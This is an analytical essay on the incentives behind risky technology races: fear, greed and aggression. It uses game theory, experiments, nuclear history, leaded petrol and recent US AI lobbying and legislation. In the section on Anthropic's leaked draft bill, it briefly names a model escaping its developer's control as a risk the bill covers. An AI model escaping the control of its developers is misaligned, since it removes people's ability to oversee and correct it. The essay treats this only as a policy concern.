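A state that is behind in a technology race may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology without waiting, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire, because a state may respond by using a more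 powerful version it had thought too dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so their choices did not depend only on their appetite for risk.

Armstrong's teams choose only once, but rivals who compete over time can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.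 If it is high enough, perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium.

A "low" risk in this sense can be alarming. Suppose that two equal firms increase their profits by 20% a year if both race at full speed, that safety knowledge advances half as fast, and that racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster. Keeping pace with safety knowledge would reduce profit growth to 10% a year, so the firms would prefer joint restraint only if the annual risk from racing were above about 10%. Below that level, they would race even if they trusted each other completely, so fear of rivals would not be the cause. The public, which has far more to lose than the firms' profits, would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

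Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their teams can use information only to decide whether cutting corners is worthwhile, while rivals who keep interacting can also use it to detect a breach and respond. Openness is therefore most useful when the parties can still change course, and it may be harmful in the last stage of a race between near equals.

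### Experiments that separate fear from greed

These models assume that players respond to every change in their payoffs. Researchers have tested this by raising either fear or greed while holding the other constant, but they have gotten conflicting results.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used eight versions of the game. Greed was either 100 or 300 points, and lowering the payoff for cooperating alone raised fear by a factor of about 1.6. In one study, students and online workers played all eight games and learned the results only at the end. Greed reduced cooperation, but fear had no significant effect. In another study, 1,609 online workers each played a single game, and neither greed nor fear had a significant effect. Only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection mattered. An earlier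 paper from the same project, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021), concluded that greed mattered more than fear, but this was before the team ran the single-game study.

Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, made much larger changes. In Bogotá, 156 students played three games for ten rounds each: a baseline, one with five times as much greed, and one with five times as much fear. Some students changed partners every round and others kept the same one.

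| Game | Greed | Fear | Cooperation with changing partners | Cooperation with the same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 20% | 71% |
| High greed | 500 | 100 | 15% | 55% |
| High fear | 100 | 500 | 7% | 57% |

With changing partners, fear did much more damage than greed.

The size of the changes probably explains part of the disagreement, since people may ignore a moderate increase in fear but not a fivefold one. Experience may explain more, because Mantilla's students saw the result of each round and learned what it was like to be exploited, while Gächter's participants chose without that experience. Gächter and colleagues also measured fear as a percentage of the payoff for mutual defection. Whenever they raised that payoff to reduce the gain from cooperation, they kept the percentage constant but doubled fear in points. Some of the effect they attributed to the gain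 from cooperation may therefore have been due to fear.

States are more like the students who kept the same partner, and for those students fear and greed reduced cooperation about equally. But in the high-fear game, players' choices depended more on whether their partner had cooperated in the previous round. This suggests that a record of restraint may matter most where being exploited would do the most harm.

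### Fear in nuclear history

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely from fear that Germany would build one first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of this possibility. After the war, he said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail (Newsweek, 1947, cited in Emery-Xu et al.). German officials had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build one, but the Allies did not know this.

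By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at about that time because he thought it no longer had a purpose, but hardly anyone else left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July.

Fear of Germany thus explains why the project began and why it was so hurried, but not why it continued. It also doesn't explain the most reckless decision often attributed to it, which was to test the bomb despite concern that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller had raised this possibility in 1942. Calculations made it seem very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the test. The test took place ten weeks after Germany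 surrendered, so the wish to defeat Japan, the effort already invested and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union are better explanations. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If so, the project's leaders saw the Soviet Union as a rival well before the German threat disappeared, although it was then an ally and had no bomb.

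In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which Trager describes as an attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control through the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

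Fear explains the quarrel over which side should act first well. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviet Union might then refuse inspection. If the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own programme first, it would be at the mercy of a country that still had bombs. But a better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to surrender it. If either government preferred having the bomb to a world in which nobody had it, the two were not in a stag hunt, and reassurance alone would not have produced agreement.

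The belief in a "missile gap" favoring the Soviet Union in the late 1950s was mistaken. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would think they had lost the race and give way. US Air Force estimates put the Soviet arsenal at hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40.

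Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to show how a state that wrongly believes it is behind may take more risks. The explanation fits the years up to 1961. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built more than 90% of them after learning that it was ahead. Fear of what the Soviet Union might build next may explain some of these. Domestic politics probably explains many, because John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and the Air Force benefited from high estimates of Soviet strength. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to reduce its disadvantage, and nearly started a nuclear war. This resembles the gamble that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe, by a capable and hostile state that is behind.

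### The United States and China

The most common argument from fear today is that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped. Vice-President JD Vance made this point in an interview with the New York Times in May 2025, and two months later the White House titled its national AI strategy "Winning the Race". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the case for sacrificing regulation to win the race depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules would slow a country down, and that racing ahead without them makes the country safer.

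China might well continue if the United States paused alone, but that is little evidence of whether it would accept a joint pause, the kind of option that the British memorandum of 1903 left out. China's present speed is not conclusive evidence either, because a government would race whether it wanted to dominate the world or feared that the United States would. Chinese officials face the same uncertainty about the United States.

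Some evidence suggests that both governments see a common interest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither step required a government to give up much that it valued, so they are weak evidence of willingness to slow down.

People who see the race as a stag hunt think each country would prefer common restraint if it could rely on the other. That may be true if both governments believe that uncontrolled AI would probably ruin them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to the two countries, and their model allows either racing or restraint at intermediate levels of risk. But a government that thinks the danger is small or the prize is enormous would rather win. Russian president Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that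 whoever led in AI would rule the world. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to exploit a rival's restraint, even if it also feared disaster.

Another reply is that the race matters less than its supporters claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage. Jervis's point about vulnerability supports this. The United States and China are large, and each has nuclear weapons that could probably survive an attack, so falling a few months behind need not cause either to collapse. The reply fails if AI could find and destroy those weapons, or if the first country to automate AI research could pull ahead permanently. A small lead would then be decisive, and, according to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger would be greatest when two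 countries knew they were almost level.

Talk of a race may also help to create one. Han, a computer scientist who models technology races, notes that belief in an AI race may lead people to cut corners on safety whether or not the race is real. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly describes the weakening of AI risk thresholds as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the payoffs given earlier, restraint is a country's better choice only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back. Suppose that both countries' estimates start at 60%, and that American politicians then announce that China will never stop. Americans lower their estimate of Chinese restraint, and officials in Beijing, who hear the same speeches, lower their estimate of American restraint. If both estimates fall to 40%, both countries race,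 and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

Attempts to win safely can have a similar effect. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep a military advantage. China may have little reason to take risks if the restrictions leave it hopelessly behind, but judging by the models and the laboratory race, it may take more risks to catch up if they leave it capable, resentful and slightly behind. American companies could then cite real evidence of Chinese recklessness when arguing against safety rules at home.

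## Greed, private profit and organised interests

Fear of being overtaken can explain why a company will not slow down alone, but not why it would oppose a law that slows all its competitors too. American AI companies can argue that such a law would not slow Chinese ones. But companies have also fought safety rules when foreign competition was a minor concern, mostly because the rules would have cost them money.

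A law that binds every company removes the extra gain from pressing ahead while others hold back, so companies that oppose such a law are not quite acting from greed in the exact sense. They must be better off when no company shows restraint than when all do, like the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe when the risk of disaster is low. They then face no dilemma among themselves, only a conflict with the people who bear the risk. The puzzle is how a few companies can get their way against far more voters.

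### Ten companies and 100 million citizens

An answer comes from Olson's work on group size. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million citizens by $20 each. The companies would lose $1 billion and the citizens would gain $2 billion, so the country would be better off with the rule.

Now suppose that a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $20 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it even if the other nine gave nothing. The citizens could fund an equally effective campaign with 10 cents each. But one citizen's 10 cents would pay for only a hundred-millionth of it and would return about four millionths of a cent to that citizen, so a self-interested citizen would keep the money. Most citizens also have little reason to find out that the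 rule exists, since an hour spent reading about it may be worth more to them than $20.

Companies free ride on each other too. If the campaign cost $50 million, no company would pay for it alone, but three could split the cost and still profit. Ten companies can also meet and notice who has not paid. Large groups have to rely on compulsory membership, as some trade unions do, or on benefits only for members, such as cheap insurance.

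A threat to people's lives does not change this calculation much. Suppose the rule spares each citizen a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is worth $1,000 to someone who values their own life at $10 million. The total benefit is now $100 billion, a hundred times what the companies lose, but each citizen still gets back only 0.0002 cents for their 10 cents. For someone who cares about everyone's safety as much as their own, however, the same 10 cents brings $200 of benefit. A few people like this, especially rich ones, can do a lot to represent a public that has not organised itself.

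### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to four kinds of policy in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The kinds differ in whether a few people or many receive the benefits, and in whether a few or many bear the costs.

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight it out, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: those who pay organise and those who gain mostly do not, as with pollution and car safety |
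| **Many pay** | Client politics: those who gain meet little opposition, as with farm subsidies | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

Rules on catastrophic technologies mostly belong in the same category as rules on pollution and car safety. Wilson thought such rules could pass when a politician, journalist or campaigner gets the public's attention, often after a scandal or an accident, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. The public then usually loses interest, while the companies keep dealing with the regulator every week.

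This is one way regulation can be captured, so that it serves the industry it covers. Capture can happen without bribery, because regulators may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to share their views. The economist George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries often want regulation from the start, because a government can keep out new competitors or hold up prices in ways that companies cannot manage alone. On this view, the problem to expect is regulation of the wrong kind, rather than the shortage of regulation that Olson's reasoning leads one to expect.

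### Leaded petrol

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking and allowed manufacturers to build more powerful ones. Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, trace what happened next through letters from the period. In October 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about this, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments but that the average street would probably have no detectable lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

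General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the danger, because it expected the public to distrust a study by the company. At first the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions, but each revision of the terms made them stricter. By June 1924 the Bureau had to send its manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later the newly created Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, obtained the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other, in case the letters leaked.

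In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters soon learned that workers had also died at plants in Ohio and at Deepwater, New Jersey, where the New York Times counted more than 300 cases of poisoning in two years. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that leaded petrol posed no danger to the public.

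The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. A representative of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the companies should have to prove it harmless before selling it. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had warned in a speech a month earlier that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated.

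The committee tested 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). But it warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that a short study could not detect, and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government did not follow this advice. Ethyl paid for the later studies, and its own scientists did the work.

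Sales resumed, and Americans largely forgot the early bans. People took a much later ordinance against leaded petrol to be the first of its kind (*Ethyl lead gas history*). The companies continued to influence the research for decades. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall that until the early 1970s most published studies favoured the industry, which was the main funder of lead research and could restrict what scientists published. By then, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year.

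Bridbord and Hanson, at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), drafted the rule that finally limited lead in petrol for health reasons. A lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and the main manufacturer of lead additives made Bridbord testify under oath for two days. Industry witnesses said that up to 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery did. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order forcing it to decide. The share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. The Nation (2000) estimated that petrol had exposed about 68 million young children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987.

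Permitting leaded petrol looked less obviously wrong in 1926 than it does now. Most public health experts at the conference wanted proof of harm before supporting a ban, and doctors could not yet explain why some people with lead in their bodies showed no symptoms. The failure to continue independent research is easier to condemn, because the research would have cost little and the government's own experts had asked for it. The companies' incentives helped to keep the government ignorant, so in this case its ignorance is not a reason to rule out incentives as a cause of weak regulation.

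While secretly working as a consultant for Ethyl, an Ohio health official named Emery Hayhurst wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. He privately sympathised with a colleague who thought that lead did not belong in the human body, but he doubted that a country with such strict rules could "survive among the nations", an argument from foreign competition that evidently dates back at least a century.

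### Slow poison and sudden disaster

Leaded petrol is an imperfect guide to catastrophic technologies. It harmed people slowly, and nobody could trace any one child's poisoning to a particular company or tank of petrol. This made the harm easy to deny, but the slowness also gave the country time to correct its mistake. A society that waited 50 years to restrain an engineered pathogen might act too late.

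Ethyl's owners lost nothing when a child's intelligence suffered, but a company whose AI system or virus caused a catastrophe would probably not survive, and its managers might die. This should make such companies much more careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion by taking a step with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so the step looks profitable even though the expected damage is $200 billion.

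Sudden harm may also be easier to regulate than gradual harm, provided it starts small. The deaths of five workers led to bans within weeks, while the slow poisoning of millions of children led to none for decades. A minor accident with a dangerous technology might therefore do more to overcome lobbying than years of warnings, but this would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

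### The "glittering prize"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei applied the argument about profit to his own industry. He wrote that companies could earn trillions of dollars a year from AI, and that this was making even the simplest safety measures difficult to adopt. He called this a trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. He added that data centres account for a substantial fraction of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the companies. If he is right, officials may already agree with the companies' lobbyists.

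Amodei's essay is an insider's admission, but only partly one against his own interest. He co-founded Anthropic, whose valuation had risen more than sixfold in about a year. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, though not the wish to win. The export controls on chips that he recommended would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he dismissed substantially slowing AI as untenable, which left Anthropic free to carry on. He has since called for a slower pace.

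American AI legislation gives his argument some support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom said the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security. This was a serious objection, and the veto alone does not show that lobbying caused it.

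A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Both states passed laws despite the companies' objections, but these were weaker than the original bills.

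Many companies would rather have one national law than fifty state ones, and some would rather have neither. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium from the budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the idea, because an attempted compromise had just collapsed and even the moratorium's leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Its opponents were also well organised, and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who understood that they stood to lose power. In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same goal through an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

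### Campaign money

Companies and investors on both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the larger super PAC network on the industry's side, favours light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for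 Democrats and another for Republicans.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
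| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Supporters of AI regulation have outspent its opponents, although Olson's example would lead one to expect the opponents to spend far more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), using a tracker with a slightly lower total of $72.3 million, found that groups favouring AI safety or opposing the industry had spent $44.4 million and the other side $27.9 million. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, helped to pay for the campaign for safeguards. AI regulation is starting to look like Wilson's interest-group politics, in which both sides are organised and well funded. The public may benefit from this, but that depends on Anthropic's interests continuing to overlap with the public's.

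Neither side gained much from its spending. Most Republicans supported by either network lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Tomorrow Together, a group that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, because more voters named concerns such as corruption and the cost of living.

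Money may still influence politicians even when it doesn't change who wins. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described punishing lawmakers like Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, as one of the industry's aims. A legislator considering sponsoring the next AI bill will know that doing so could attract $8 million of hostile advertising. But Micah Lasher, who won Bores's primary, also campaigned on AI safety, and Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

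The sums are also small compared with what is at stake. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American interest groups spent so little on politics if the government could do so much for them. If $79 million could secure trillions of dollars in revenue, the companies should have spent far more. Perhaps campaign money buys less influence than people assume, and companies gain more of it from their expertise, their access to officials and their importance to the economy.

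### A bill written by a company

Anthropic is a test of whether a company that campaigns for safeguards will also write strong ones. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

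The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result.

This is better than Ethyl's arrangement with the Bureau of Mines, which let the company veto publication. But the evaluators would need no licence, and a company that can choose its own evaluator can reward a lenient one by hiring it again. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He concluded that Anthropic's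 business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked for existing proposals to be put into legal language, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking Congress to pass it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

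The terms fit Stigler's theory fairly well, because they would give Anthropic one set of rules instead of many and make it hard for officials to stop a release. There may also be a more innocent explanation, that the company asked for what it thought a reluctant Congress would pass. Congress has shown little enthusiasm even for that. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

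### Companies that ask for rules

Companies support regulation often enough to cast doubt on simple explanations based on greed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the chemical company DuPont came to support the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Such companies may be seeking an advantage over their competitors, but no behaviour could count against a theory that explains opposition to a rule as greed and support for it as regulatory capture. A fairer test is whether a particular rule would cost its corporate supporters more or less than their rivals.

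Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A law that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that such rules often attract both supporters who believe in the cause and supporters who profit from it. He called them Baptists and bootleggers, after the two groups that benefited when American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales.

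This objection is weaker against the state AI laws. Amodei notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act applies to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic supported a law that burdened it but not its smallest competitors. Anthropic may still have gained, because it already published safety plans and the law required its rivals to do the same. A rule can benefit both a company and the public, and sometimes it can pass only because it benefits both.

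Governments also pass laws that most of an industry opposes. The EPA restricted lead in petrol against the wishes of oil companies, lead companies and some public health scientists. Bridbord and Hanson credit the creation of the EPA and the Clean Air Act of 1970, without which no federal agency would have had clear authority to act. It also helped that lead ruined the catalytic converters car manufacturers needed to meet new pollution standards, so one powerful industry no longer shared another's interests.

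The AI industry has suffered defeats too. In November 2026 voters rejected its position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. People near a data centre may face higher bills, noise and pollution, which gives a fairly small group a strong reason to organise. But the risk of a global catastrophe is spread across every district, so no group of neighbours has the same reason to fight it. The industry has also been better at weakening safety laws than at preventing them. SB 53 passed over the objections of technology trade groups, but it mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing and gives California no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

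## Aggression and the pursuit of dominance

Governments sometimes want to harm a rival, and may accept losses or danger themselves to weaken it. This is aggression, and it differs from a company's opposition to a safety rule, which may be meant only to protect profits. Aggression is hard to prove because a government acting out of fear often does the same things as one seeking dominance.

### How aggression breaks a stag hunt

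Take the stag hunt again, with T, R, P and S equal to 3, 4, 2 and 1. Two states that trust each other both show restraint and get 4 each. Now suppose that each state subtracts a times its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4a. A state that presses ahead alone gets 3 − a, because its rival gets only 1. Mutual restraint is stable as long as

4 − 4a ≥ 3 − a,

which means that a can be at most one third.

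| Weight on the rival's payoff (a) | T | R | P | S | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | No amount is enough |

The money, territory or safety at stake is the same in every row, so the rows add no fear or greed to the original game. An aggressive state is willing to give up one point to make its rival lose three. Even mild aggression makes restraint harder, because at a weight of 0.2 each state must be 75% sure of the other's restraint, instead of 50%, before showing restraint itself.

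One aggressor is enough to end mutual restraint. It presses ahead whatever its rival does, so a peaceful rival that knows this also presses ahead, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. An outsider who sees both states racing cannot tell from their conduct which is the aggressor.

A danger to both sides makes aggression less tempting, but only if the aggressor expects to be harmed too. In general, mutual restraint is stable if a is no more than (R − T) / (R − S). Suppose the technology is so dangerous that both states lose a further 3 points whenever either presses ahead. T then falls to 0 and S to −2, which raises the limit on a from one third to two thirds. If the shared loss is large enough, only a state that minds its rival's success about as much as it values its own will still press ahead.

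### States that want more than security

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the political scientist Glaser (1992) called a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. His word covers both greed and aggression as this discussion defines them, so "expansionist" is less confusing here. Glaser avoided "expansionist" because an insecure state may also expand, for example by seizing a buffer zone. He also argued that earlier theories had overlooked states that are both insecure and expansionist. A state can have either feature, both or neither, and each of these four kinds calls for a different response.

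| | Wants only security | Wants more than security |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels safe** | Little response needed | Deter it |
| **Feels threatened** | Reassure it with defensive forces, restraint and arms control | Deter it without frightening it further, which may be impossible |

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) suggested that Russia may belong in the last group. Its leaders thought that Ukraine should be part of Russia and also felt threatened by NATO's expansion. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the 2022 invasion. Admitting Ukraine to NATO would have made Russia less secure, while giving up on expansion might only have delayed the attack. In Glaser's view, NATO's slow approach apparently combined the drawbacks of both options, because it may have frightened Russia without deterring it.

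The same difficulty affects agreements on dangerous technologies. A government motivated only by fear has good reason to keep an agreement once it can see that its rival is keeping it. A government that also seeks dominance may want the agreement's protection but still cheat when it has the opportunity.

### Relative gains

Political scientists argued over a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Realists, who think that the lack of a world government makes states compete for security, held that a state may refuse a beneficial deal if its rival would gain more from it. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* gives the example of two states that agree to cut their nuclear arsenals. Each will ask whether it is giving up more than the other.

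Joseph Grieco turned the realist claim into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the state values the deal at

U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures its sensitivity to the gap. This equals (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k does not change which outcome the state prefers, and it leaves V minus k/(1 + k) times W. Grieco's state therefore behaves exactly like an aggressor whose a equals k/(1 + k), and a k of one half is enough to bring the stag hunt to its breaking point.

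But Grieco was describing states that fear a partner will turn its larger gain into military power and use it against them. A state that wants to dominate its partner would apply the same formula for a different reason.

Robert Powell, another participant in the debate, thought that both sides had mistaken an effect for a cause, as Steven Miller explains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). How much a state cares about its rival's gains depends on how dangerous its situation is, so k is something to explain, not a fixed trait of the state. Two allies hardly mind which of them gains more from a trade deal, but they might mind much more if one could use its gains to conquer the other. On this view, a government can lower a rival's k by making the rival safer, but this will work less well if the rival simply wants to dominate.

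Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. Suppose a state cares only about the gap between its own payoff and the average payoff of all other states, and a deal would give it 1 point and its partner 3. With only two states, it would refuse because it would fall 2 points behind. With eleven states, its partner's gain would raise the average of the other ten by only 0.3, so the state would come out 0.7 ahead and accept.

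In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on them. Even if Snidal was right, his result gives little reason for optimism about AI, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. It may not help with global catastrophes either. If preventing one benefits all eleven states equally, the gaps between them do not change, so a state that cared only about those gaps would have no reason to contribute.

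### The secret Soviet programme

Biological weapons offer an unusually good test of motives, because one superpower gave them up on its own while the other secretly built more.

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the government documents behind this decision. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the programme, and the biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. Nixon's scientific advisers recommended destroying the stocks. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much.

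According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The country would therefore lose very little by being the only one to show restraint, so Nixon could choose restraint without trusting the Soviet Union or being especially peaceful.

Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union at first opposed this but changed its position in 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of the weapons, but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspected site.

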